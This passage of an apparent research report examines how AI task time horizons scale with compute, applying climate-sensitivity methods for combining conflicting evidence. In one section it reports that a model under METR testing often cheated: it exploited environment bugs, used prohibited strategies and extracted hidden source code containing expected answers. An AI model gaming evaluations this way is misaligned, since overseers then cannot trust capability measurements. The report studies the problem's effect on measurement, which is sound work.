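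The table repeats the exercise for compute, using elasticities of 0.15, the value from the simplest theory, and 0.9, at which ten times the compute would multiply the time horizon by eight. Like the earlier calculations, it assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Evidence | What an elasticity of 0.15 requires | What an elasticity of 0.9 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of 0.44 to 0.74 within model families | The slopes are three to five times too steep | The slopes are a fifth to a half too shallow |
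| Time horizons growing 3.4-fold a year | Algorithms improve about 700-fold a year | Algorithms get slightly worse |
| Time horizons growing 8-fold a year | Algorithms improve about 200,000-fold a year | Algorithms improve twofold a year |

Published central estimates of algorithmic progress run from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so an elasticity of 0.15 looks very hard to defend for METR's tasks. Rejecting it only requires that average loss understate how fast models stop making the errors that ruin long tasks, and the link between average loss and those errors was already the theory's weakest assumption. An elasticity of 0.9 fits badly with the slower trend but is barely compatible with the faster one, because a twofold yearly gain is at the bottom of Epoch AI's 80% interval. Distillation of the smaller models could also have flattened the slopes within families. The evidence on compute,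 like the evidence on climate, therefore counts more strongly against very low values than against very high ones.

### Multiplying the evidence together

Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods into a probability for each value of S. In simplified form:

probability of S, given the evidence ∝ prior × process likelihood × historical likelihood × ancient likelihood

The prior is the probability someone gives each value before seeing the evidence. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1.

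The lines of evidence don't have to give the same answer. Sherwood and colleagues give an example in which one line shows S to be above 3 K and another shows it to be between 0 and 4 K. These ranges look very different, but together they put S between 3 and 4 K. However, if one line's range is too narrow and excludes the true value, the combined range will exclude it too, however strongly the other lines support it.

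Multiplication also assumes that the lines of evidence have independent errors. If a thermometer has a standard error of 2°C, averaging its reading with one from an equally accurate instrument that works on a different principle reduces the error to 1.4°C. Reading the same thermometer twice doesn't help, because it repeats the same error. If the second thermometer came from the same factory, the gain would depend on what causes their errors. In *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, Cooke and Wielicki (2018) warn that simple statistical rules of thumb easily mislead people who combine different kinds of evidence.

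Sherwood and colleagues therefore looked for errors that could affect more than one line of evidence. Some of these errors would partly cancel out. For example, a mistake about how strongly airborne particles cool the planet would probably push the historical and ice-age estimates in opposite directions. The team ignored such errors, which if anything makes the final range too wide.

They found one serious case where errors in two lines of evidence would add up. The warm parts of the tropical Pacific have recently warmed more than the cool parts, and climate models don't fully reproduce this. If the pattern is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, both the process and the historical estimates of S are too high. To test the effect, the team assumed that the two lines shared an error of 0.21 on λ, within total errors of 0.44 and 0.55. The 90% range from those two lines widened only slightly,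 from 2.2–6.9 K to 2.1–7.4 K, because most of each line's error is independent of the other's.

They also studied a third ancient climate, a burst of warming 56 million years ago, but left it out of the main calculation. Scientists infer its temperature and carbon dioxide levels from the same kinds of traces they use for the warm period three million years ago, so the two reconstructions probably share errors. The team also had little basis for judging how differently feedbacks worked in such a warm world.

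### Taking evidence away

The main calculation gives a median of 3.1 K. Sherwood and colleagues then repeated it without each line in turn, and with another prior:

| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 2.6–3.9 K | 2.3–4.7 K |
| Without process evidence | 2.4–4.1 K | 2.0–5.2 K |
| Without the historical record | 2.3–3.7 K | 2.0–4.6 K |
| Without the warm ancient period | 2.5–4.0 K | 2.2–5.1 K |
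| Without the ice ages | 2.6–4.1 K | 2.3–5.1 K |
| Without either ancient period | 2.6–4.6 K | 2.2–6.4 K |
| All evidence, other prior | 2.8–4.5 K | 2.4–5.7 K |
| Without process evidence, other prior | 2.8–5.2 K | 2.3–6.9 K |

The main prior treats all strengths of each feedback as equally likely. The alternative prior treats all values of the sensitivity S up to 20 K as equally likely, which gives high sensitivities much more initial probability. Switching to the alternative raised the top of the 66% range by 0.6 K, nearly as much as removing all the evidence from ancient climates did.

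The team concluded from the tests they considered plausible that the 66% range stays within 2.3–4.5 K. They left out the test without either ancient period. They also left out the tests without process evidence, because dropping that evidence would mean dismissing much of what physicists know about the climate. That's reasonable, but it is a judgement, and including the bottom row would have raised the upper limit to 5.2 K. The 2.3–4.5 K range has the same top as the range from 1979, so forty years of research mainly raised the bottom.

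The team also replaced many of the bell curves in the calculation with curves that give extreme values more probability. This widened the 66% range only to 2.5–4.0 K. The test is weaker than it may appear because it assumes that extreme errors in each line of evidence are independent.

The IPCC approximately adopted the narrower range in 2021 (Sherwood and Forest, 2024, *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*). *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models*, from Frontiers Planet Prize, reports that the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity is now 3 K, with a "very likely" range of 2–5 K.

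### What carries over to compute

Every step so far has a counterpart for compute, but two features of the climate problem made it easier.

Climate sensitivity changes slowly, if at all. *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* points out that it isn't strictly constant, because feedbacks depend on how warm the planet already is. Sherwood and colleagues add a correction for this to each past period. They used six climate models to get the industrial-era correction to λ, which is −0.5 with a standard error of 0.3. An elasticity measured on the Llama and Qwen models of 2024 needs a similar correction before it applies to reasoning models trained in 2026, but nobody has measured it. Developers also change their methods on purpose and keep many of the changes secret, whereas cloud physics stays the same from one assessment to the next.

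The lines of evidence on climate are also more separate. A chemist who measures old air trapped in ice and an engineer who measures clouds from a satellite have little opportunity to make the same mistake. Much of the evidence on compute comes from the same few sources:

| Estimate | Depends on METR's time horizons | Includes Llama 3.1 | Depends on guesses about companies' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
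| Theory | No | No | No |
| Whitfill and colleagues' model families | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ho and colleagues' model families | For conversion | Yes | No |
| Trends over time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Board games | For conversion | No | No |

If METR's tasks are easier for AI than ordinary work of the same length, and the gap grows as models improve, nearly every elasticity in the report is too high for ordinary work. Distillation would make both the slopes within model families and the elasticity calculated from trends too low, so their agreement would not rule out this error.

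AI researchers have one large advantage in that they can run the experiment. A company could do a series of training runs with increasing compute, up to frontier scale, and measure the elasticity directly, but cost and secrecy make this difficult.

A different problem arises when researchers apply several methods to the same data. Sherwood and Forest argue that if nobody can show which method is right, researchers should average the results, and that picking one method produces too narrow a range. They think this has made most individual studies of climate sensitivity overconfident. In Ho and colleagues' data, the slopes within the Llama families imply an elasticity of about 0.62, and a regression that adjusts for release date implies about 0.45. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.10. Multiplying the two distributions as if they were independent would give 0.54 ± 0.07. Averaging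 them gives 0.54 ± 0.13, which better reflects the uncertainty because the methods are competing interpretations of largely the same scores.

### A worked example

Suppose that model families give an elasticity of 0.45 ± 0.15 and trends over time give 0.50 ± 0.25. The figures after ± are illustrative standard errors that nobody has measured.

If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and the prior treats all elasticities as equally likely, Bayes' rule reduces to an average in which each estimate is weighted by one over its squared error. The weights are 44 for the families and 16 for the trends, so the trends get 26% of the total. The combined elasticity is 0.46 ± 0.13.

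If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the weight on the trends becomes

(σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

where σ₁ is the error for families, 0.15, and σ₂ is the error for trends, 0.25. The table gives the result for three correlations. The middle one, 0.18, is the correlation that the shared error in the climate test implies.

| Correlation between errors | Weight on trends | Combined elasticity | 90% range for the gain from tenfold compute |
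|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.46 ± 0.13 | 1.8–4.7× |
| 0.18 | 22% | 0.46 ± 0.14 | 1.7–4.9× |
| 0.5 | 8% | 0.45 ± 0.15 | 1.6–5.0× |

At a correlation of 0.5, the trends add almost nothing, and the result is nearly the same as the family estimate. At 0.6 their weight is zero. Above that it is negative, because the formula uses the trends to estimate the direction of the error in the family estimate. This correction is only as good as the assumed correlation, so it would be safer to drop the trends.

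A correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates is a strong assumption. If it came from one error that shifts both equally, that error would account for five-sixths of the variance in the family estimate. For a shared error to be that large, something basic would have to be wrong, such as METR's choice of tasks.

Removing the trend estimate hardly changes the combined result, leaving a 90% range for the gain of 1.6-fold to 5.0-fold. Removing the model-family estimate widens the range to 1.2-fold to 8.2-fold. Most of this example's apparent information about compute therefore comes from a few model families, and a single new family with published compute would help more than better data on trends.

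Adding evidence from board games barely changes the combined estimate. The results for Connect Four and Pentago convert to an elasticity of 0.64. With an illustrative error of 0.5, they get 6% of the weight and move the estimate that assumes independence from 0.46 ± 0.13 to 0.47 ± 0.12.

The prior makes a larger difference. One option is to treat all elasticities as equally likely. It would be just as reasonable to consider the number of tenfold increases in compute needed to double the time horizon, and treat every value from zero to two as equally likely. This second prior favours low elasticities, since the number of tenfold increases is 0.30 divided by the elasticity. With the same two independent estimates, it lowers the central elasticity from 0.46 to 0.38 and moves the 90% range for the gain from 1.8–4.7 to about 1.5–4.1. Sherwood and Forest think that a probability should express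 what someone would actually bet, which rules out choosing a prior merely because it looks neutral. For compute, the simplest approach would be to publish the range under both priors.

The largest adjustment is for changes in method. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the elasticity for 2026 models could differ from that for 2024 models by a standard error of 0.2. This error affects every estimate from older models in the same way, so it has to be added after combining them, and more estimates from models of the same age can't reduce it. It widens the result to 0.46 ± 0.24, so ten times the compute would multiply the time horizon by between 1.2 and about 7.

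### How forecasters of AI have combined evidence

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known attempt to combine several lines of evidence about AI and compute. It estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used several methods, which she called "anchors", including comparisons with the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up and with the computation in evolution. Each anchor gave a spread of possible answers, and she averaged these spreads, giving more weight to the anchors she found more plausible.

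Cotra put all her anchors in one unit and stated her judgements as weights that a critic could change. But a weighted average treats the anchors as rival theories of which only one is right. It doesn't measure how well each possible answer explains all the evidence, so agreement between anchors can't narrow the range as it did for climate. Averaging the two elasticities above with equal weights gives 0.48 ± 0.21, which is less certain than the family estimate alone. However, averaging prevents one bad anchor from ruling out the truth, so it is a sensible choice for anchors as speculative as the evolution anchor, where nobody could say what we would observe if the anchor were wrong.

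Epoch AI built a similar forecast in 2023. It extended a scaling law to estimate the compute at which a model could write text, such as a scientific paper, that human judges can't tell from an expert's. Polls of its own staff supplied some of the other inputs, including how much more text human judges need than an ideal judge to spot the difference. The median for that input was 53 times more, and the middle 70% of the distribution ran from about 10 to 290.

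In its forecast, Epoch AI lowered the probability of small compute requirements because training runs had reached about 10^25 FLOP without producing transformative AI, which would be surprising if that much compute were enough. This step resembles applying a likelihood. Epoch AI then made a cruder adjustment because its method gives something closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. It multiplied the distance from 10^25 FLOP by 5/7 on the logarithmic scale, which turns a requirement of 10^32 FLOP into 10^30. This hundredfold reduction doesn't follow from any measurement. Epoch AI also multiplied uncertain inputs along a single chain of reasoning instead of combining independent lines of evidence, so a mistake in the scaling law would carry through to the end.

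Both forecasts concern the compute needed to reach a goal. In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research came closer to estimating the capability gained from each tenfold increase in compute. He estimated that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes an AI about 1.2 standard deviations better within a human profession, and also lets a developer run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. After six such increases, the AI would be 7.2 standard deviations better, with about 700 times as many copies running nearly four times as fast.

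He says 1.2 sounds more precise than it is, and that he means a bit above one, with "huge error bars". He relied mainly on exams and OpenAI's reasoning models, which both suggested about one standard deviation. The brain comparison, at two to six, raised his estimate somewhat. He also mentions AlphaGo Zero, at two to four, or nearer one without search. He gives no numerical weights, but if the analogies together pointed to between 3 and 4.5, giving them only 6% to 10% of the weight in a weighted average would raise the result from 1.0 to 1.2.

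Part of the increase also comes from Greenblatt estimating gains after AI has taken over AI research. He expects progress by then to look more like the brain comparison, and he says his estimates for models at today's level are probably substantially lower.

The definition is the weakest part when judged by the steps that Sherwood and colleagues followed. Greenblatt means effective compute gained through better algorithms, which can make a model cheaper and faster as well as smarter. Training with ten times as much hardware wouldn't make a model cheaper or faster, since a larger model costs more to run. He also notes that he mixes standard deviations among people who take an exam with those among people in a profession.

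Greenblatt's choice of scale also matters. In an alternative version, each tenfold increase improves a model's rank among professionals by a factor of 20. One such increase would move a model ranked 2,700th in a profession of two million people to 135th, while a gain of 1.2 standard deviations would move it to about 27th. Greenblatt prefers standard deviations overall but thinks ranks might work better around the level of top humans. By Sherwood and Forest's argument, the range should then include results from both scales.

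As a rough cross-check, he supposes that AI takes two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about three standard deviations. Five more years of progress at that rate would add 7.5 standard deviations, close to the 7.2 from his main method. But he assumed the two years for the example, so the match isn't independent support.

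Greenblatt didn't write down likelihoods or model shared errors, but we can still check how his estimate changes when evidence is removed. Removing the analogies to the brain and AlphaGo Zero lowers it from 1.2 to about 1.0, a change well within his error bars. Removing the exams and the reasoning models instead leaves only the analogies, and the estimate at least doubles unless one uses the lower figure for AlphaGo Zero. His estimate therefore depends almost entirely on five models from one company, and for most of them the difference in compute is an outsider's guess.

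## When the sources disagree

Greenblatt's evidence ranges from about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute, based on exams, to as many as six, based on brains. A weighted average would combine these estimates into one number even if one of them were wrong or they measured different things. So researchers should try to find out why estimates differ before combining them. Once they know the reason, they can often correct for it, and only the remaining disagreement has to widen the range.

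Some conflicts disappear at this stage. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model told METR that it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, while the company's capability index rose only 1.9 times as fast as before. Both can be true because the employees were describing their own work in informal polls and interviews, whereas the index reflects the whole company's progress, which also depends on compute and on work that AI speeds up less.

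### Different methods

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times more compute to make their models about 5.5 times larger and train them on only 1.8 times more data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should each grow by about 3.2 times instead. Lourie and colleagues recount that early language models had too little training data because of the older advice.

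Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, following Kaplan's older advice reduces loss more slowly than using the best split. For a developer that starts from the best split, the first tenfold increase in compute removes 28% of the reducible loss under Kaplan's advice, compared with 30% under the best split. After a 10,000-fold increase, 32% of the reducible loss remains under Kaplan's advice, compared with 24% under the best split, and the average exponent is about 0.12 instead of 0.155. Anyone who measured the benefit of compute on models built with Kaplan's advice would have underestimated it.

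In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result on two web datasets and found three reasons it differed from Hoffmann's. Kaplan's group hadn't counted the compute used by the model's last layer, which is a large share of the total in a small model. The group's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises, was too long for small models. The group also hadn't tuned the optimiser separately for each scale. Once Porian's team corrected all three, the results agreed closely with Hoffmann's.

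Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested another cause, the way the learning rate falls during training. Porian and colleagues tested this and found that carefully decaying the learning rate wasn't essential. A plausible explanation for a conflict between sources can be wrong, so it needs its own test.

Their explanation may be compatible with later work that seems to contradict part of it. Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six different ways and got a reasonable scaling law each time, but they were studying how well the law fits rather than how to divide compute between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* reports that the choice of count barely changes the main results. But it found that some errors do matter, including those that add a fixed amount to every model's count, because a fixed amount is a larger share of a small model.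 Leaving out a layer could have a similar effect.

Averaging the two recommendations would have meant making models about 4.2 times larger for ten times the compute, which neither group's evidence supported. Once researchers found the faults in the older method, they could stop using its result.

### Different scoring

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and got three very different time horizons from the same runs. The model often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, so the result depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

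| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

If someone compares this model with an honest one trained on a tenth of the compute, switching from the first rule to the last raises the elasticity by nearly 1.4, three times the value that Whitfill and colleagues measured. An ordinary margin of error doesn't include the effect of choosing a different rule.

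METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, which counts against the highest figure. The lowest figure, which treats cheating as failure, may be too low because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Treating cheating as failure is also questionable in a hacking test, since breaking into the test environment is itself a hacking skill. And if larger models cheat more often, this rule will make the gain from compute look too small.

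Researchers who agree on which attempts succeeded can still disagree about the curve that turns successes into a time horizon. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but the relationship was nearly linear elsewhere. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An elasticity measured between 2 and 30 minutes would be too high for models with longer horizons.

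Naam objects to METR's chart, arguing that test designers favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while internal data from OpenAI and Google come from messier work. If so, METR's horizons and the companies' could both be accurate for their own tasks. A researcher should then report a separate elasticity for each kind of work, because an average would describe neither.

### Different priors and inputs

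Sherwood and colleagues' estimate of climate sensitivity has a rival based on the same equations. A 2022 reanalysis replaced their prior and revised many of their inputs:

| Analysis | Median | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues | 3.1 K | 2.6–3.9 K | 2.3–4.7 K |
| 2022 reanalysis | 2.16 K | 1.75–2.7 K | 1.55–3.2 K |

The reanalysis reached a lower estimate because it used different inputs. It also changed the prior. Sherwood and colleagues had chosen theirs by judgement, while the reanalysis calculated one from the statistical model, aiming for 66% ranges that would contain the truth about 66% of the time over many uses. With the original inputs, the new statistics raised the estimate slightly.

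Some of the new inputs reflected more recent evidence, and others changed how the evidence was combined. Sherwood and colleagues halved the warming that climate models produce when carbon dioxide quadruples, although a quadrupling adds about 2.1 times as much heating as a doubling. They argued that halving brought S closer to the final warming in long simulations of a doubling. The reanalysis rejected that argument and also assumed that final warming exceeds S by 13.5% instead of 6%.

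The two 66% ranges overlap by only 0.1 K. Someone who can't judge the inputs has no good reason to choose one analysis over the other, and reporting only the overlap would be far too confident. Weighting the two analyses equally gives a 66% range of roughly 2.0–3.5 K, which is wider than either original range.

Researchers can find the source of this kind of conflict by changing one choice at a time. In the last section's worked example for compute, a different prior lowered the elasticity from 0.46 to 0.38. Assuming a different rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed, can change a trend-based estimate much more, so debating priors would be a distraction there too.

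### A wrong model

The simplest theory gives an elasticity of about 0.15, while Whitfill and colleagues measured 0.454. Fogelson and colleagues present the theory as a simple mechanism for the measured pattern. It does explain why the pattern is a power law, but the measured elasticity is about three times as large. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so at least one of the theory's assumptions is probably wrong for these tasks.

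To match the measurement, the error rate per step would have to fall by 65% with tenfold compute instead of 30%. At least four things could explain the difference:

| Possible explanation | What would close the gap by itself | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss hides progress on the errors that ruin tasks | Those errors fall by 65% while average reducible loss falls by 30% | Measure errors on single steps within a model family |
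| The irreducible loss is higher than the rounded value of 1.7 that Gundlach and colleagues use | It is about 1.78 | Measure loss in larger, well-tuned training runs |
| Larger models repair more of their mistakes | Tenfold compute halves the share left unrepaired | Plant mistakes in a model's work and count the repairs |
| Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty | The families' horizons grew mostly within Fithian's easy stretch | Compare slopes below and above 30 minutes |

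The second explanation can't easily account for the whole difference. If it did, more than half of the loss that is reducible at 10^25 FLOP under Gundlach and colleagues' formula would have to be irreducible. But the explanations can combine. The measured gain from tenfold compute is about twice the theoretical one, so two effects that each account for a factor of 1.4 would be enough to explain the difference.

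Distillation can't explain the gap, because it would make the measured slope too shallow and the true gap even larger. The gap might shrink at greater scale, though, if the elasticity declines as Whitfill and colleagues' curved fit suggests.

Averaging 0.15 and 0.454 gives 0.30, which implies that ten times the compute doubles the time horizon, but that average isn't based on any model of how AI systems complete tasks. It would be better to centre the range on the measurement and use the theory as a reason to give low values some probability, especially for models larger than those in the sample. If someone tests the explanations and finds that one accounts for the gap, they can correct the theory and use it properly.

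### Pooling estimates that still disagree

Greenblatt's four kinds of evidence, for example, still conflict after such checks. The estimates below are in standard deviations gained with ten times the compute. The figures after ± are illustrative standard errors, since nobody has measured the real ones. The last two columns give each estimate's weight under two methods.

| Evidence | Gain | Simple weighting | Random effects |
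|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 1.0 ± 0.5 | 53% | 35% |
| Coding and mathematics contests | 1.0 ± 0.7 | 27% | 29% |
| Go | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 13% | 22% |
| Brains | 4.5 ± 1.5 | 6% | 14% |

Simple weighting, the method in the last section's worked example, weights each estimate by one over its squared error. It gives 1.5 ± 0.4, or a 90% range of about 0.9 to 2.1. That range excludes the central estimates for both Go and brains. The method assumes that all four estimates measure the same true gain and differ from it only by random error, so each new estimate narrows the range, however badly it fits the others.

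A statistic called Q tests whether the stated errors can explain the disagreement. To calculate it, we divide each estimate's distance from the weighted mean by that estimate's standard error, square the result and add up the four squares. If the stated errors were right, Q would average 3, one less than the number of estimates, and would be 7.8 or higher only about one time in 20. Here it is 7.8, so the estimates probably differ for reasons that their errors don't cover, which statisticians call heterogeneity.

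A random-effects model allows for this by assuming that every kind of evidence has its own true gain. The true gains vary around a common mean with a standard deviation of τ, which a widely used formula estimates from Q:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

Here k is the number of estimates, w is each estimate's simple weight before conversion to a percentage, and Σ means "add up over all the estimates". The top of the fraction, 4.8, is the disagreement beyond what chance would produce. The bottom is 4.6, so τ² and τ are both about 1.0.

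The model then adds τ² to every estimate's squared error and recalculates the weights. This makes the weights more equal, because a small stated error adds less to an estimate's weight when the true gains differ. The mean rises to 1.9, with a standard error of 0.7.

That 0.7 is the uncertainty in the average gain across many kinds of evidence. A prediction for a new case, such as hacking, must also include the spread between cases, which is 1.0. Combining the two gives √(0.7² + 1.0²), or about 1.2. The prediction is therefore 1.9 ± 1.2, with an error three times as large as the one from simple weighting. Assuming a bell curve, the 90% range runs from about zero to 3.9.

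Even this is probably too narrow, because four estimates are too few to estimate τ precisely. A standard 95% interval for τ runs from zero to about 6. The random-effects model is the same as simple weighting if τ is zero, but the pooled estimate is nearly useless if τ is 6.

### Other ways to allow for conflict

Physicists often deal with conflicting measurements by scaling up all the errors by the same factor until the measurements are consistent. The factor is the square root of Q/(k − 1), which is 1.6 here, so 1.5 ± 0.4 becomes 1.5 ± 0.6. This is easy to do, but it doesn't change the central estimate or the weights, because it treats every source as equally overconfident. It makes most sense when the measurements are of one well-defined quantity.

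A bias term is more useful when there is a specific reason to distrust a source. The Go estimate comes from the steep part of one training run, and the brain estimate relies on a correlation that may have other causes. Suppose, again for illustration, that the Go figure is too high by 1.5 ± 1.0 and the brain figure by 2.0 ± 2.0. After correction, the figures become 1.5 ± 1.4 and 2.5 ± 2.5, the pooled result is 1.1 ± 0.4, and the sources no longer conflict. The result now depends on two guesses about bias, so whoever makes them should publish them and show how the result changes under different guesses.

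If only one source is likely to be relevant, a mixture works better. It weights each source's curve by the probability that the source is the right one, then adds the curves together, as Cotra did with her anchors. With equal probabilities, the mean is 2.4, the standard deviation is 1.8, and the 90% range is about 0.2 to 5.8.

With all the sources included, the random-effects prediction for a new case is 1.9 ± 1.2. Leaving out only brains lowers it to 1.4 ± 0.8, and leaving out only Go lowers it to 1.6 ± 1.2. Leaving out either the exams or the contests raises it to 2.5, with a spread of 1.7 or 1.8. So the choice of whether to include brains changes the result about as much as the choice between simple weighting and random effects.

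A standard deviation isn't the same unit in every row, but all these methods assume it is. The exam figures use the spread among university applicants and school pupils, the contest figures use the spread among competitors, the Go figure uses Go players, and the brain figure uses the general population. A gain of one standard deviation in the general population might be much less than one among professional programmers.

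The added compute also went into different things: reinforcement learning in the contests, a longer training run in Go, and a larger brain in people. Random effects can represent differences between cases only if the cases are a reasonable sample of the kind the researcher wants to predict, and nobody sampled these four that way. I would use the pooled 1.9 ± 1.2 to show how little the four cases establish together, but not in any estimate for time horizon. A better approach would be to choose one group, such as professional security researchers, and measure where models of different sizes rank within it.

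### Choosing a cautious value

A developer still has to plan while researchers disagree. Suppose a developer's model can complete four-hour hacking tasks, and the developer wants new safeguards in place before any model can complete eight-hour tasks. It plans to test again after a fourfold increase in compute. The table uses the model-family estimate of 0.45 and the last section's illustrative error of 0.15. The top and bottom rows show the ends of the 90% range.

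| Elasticity | Growth in horizon over a fourfold step | Horizon at the next test | Largest step that at most doubles the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 1.3× | 5.4 hours | 27-fold |
| 0.45 | 1.9× | 7.5 hours | 4.7-fold |
| 0.70 | 2.6× | 10.6 hours | 2.7-fold |

If the best estimate is right, the next test will come before the model passes eight hours. But with these errors, there is about a 37% chance that the elasticity is above 0.5, in which case the model passes eight hours before the test. Few people would accept that risk if the model could then do serious damage before anyone noticed.

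How far above the best estimate the developer should plan depends on the losses from underestimating and overestimating the elasticity. Let a be the loss from underestimating it by some amount and b the loss from overestimating it by the same amount. If losses grow in proportion to the size of the error, the best planning value is the one that the true elasticity has a probability of a/(a + b) of falling below. With equal losses, this is the middle of the range, 0.45. If the loss from underestimating is three times as large, it is 0.55, and if the loss is 19 times as large, it is 0.70.

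For a capability with a danger threshold, most of the harm may come from crossing the threshold, so harm doesn't grow in proportion to the error. The developer can then base its decision directly on the chance of crossing. In the example, it could shorten the step until that chance fell from 37% to a level it was willing to defend in public.

Planning for the upper end of the range has drawbacks. If tests are spaced so that the horizon at most doubles between them, a hundredfold increase in compute would require five tests at an elasticity of 0.70, compared with three at 0.45. If the true elasticity is 0.21, two would be enough. The extra tests take staff and computing time and can delay a harmless model. If safeguards depend on the forecast alone, users may also lose access to useful abilities because of a danger that never develops.

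Cautious estimates also become more cautious when they are multiplied together. Suppose a risk calculation multiplies the gain from compute, the gain from better elicitation and the benefit to an attacker, and that the errors in these inputs are independent and equally large on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who uses the upper end of each 90% range has a 5% chance of underestimating each input, but only about a 0.2% chance of underestimating the product. That may be the right level of caution, but the analyst should choose it deliberately, once, at the end.

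A published range should keep its best estimate and both ends, since someone judging a compute cap needs the low end instead.

### What a stated range must include

The scale comes first, described in enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement. For a time horizon, that means the set of tasks, the success rate, the limit on running time and how cheating is treated. Without knowing how cheating was treated, a reader couldn't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11 hours or more than 270.

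An estimate should specify both where the compute increase starts and how large it is. Whitfill and colleagues' fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, and a model that starts beyond that range may gain less from the same increase. For a thousandfold increase, elasticities of 0.21 to 0.70 imply gains from 4-fold to about 130-fold.

Anyone giving a range should also state which methods stay fixed, including the training data, the balance between model size and data, post-training, and the tools available during tests. Someone who saw only Anthropic's scores and compute could easily have attributed the company's recent acceleration to compute, when it had other causes.

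The researcher should state the range's probability, because readers can interpret "likely range" very differently. With an elasticity of 0.45 ± 0.15, tenfold compute multiplies the horizon by 2.0 to 3.9 at 66% probability and by 1.6 to 5.0 at 90%. The researcher should also say whether the range describes the average across cases or a new case, since the two differed by almost a factor of two in the random-effects example.

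Readers should be able to see which sources the researcher dropped, why, and how including them would change the answer. Some of the evidence may be secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) handles this well by listing which important evidence METR could discuss and which it couldn't. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check those interpretations, but they can at least see how much of the conclusion depends on them.

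Finally, a range needs an expiry date. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so an estimate based on models from 2024 can be several generations old when someone reads it. The scale used to measure capabilities can also become outdated, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Six months would be a reasonable default, with an earlier review if a developer substantially changes its training method or a new model reaches the top of the scale.
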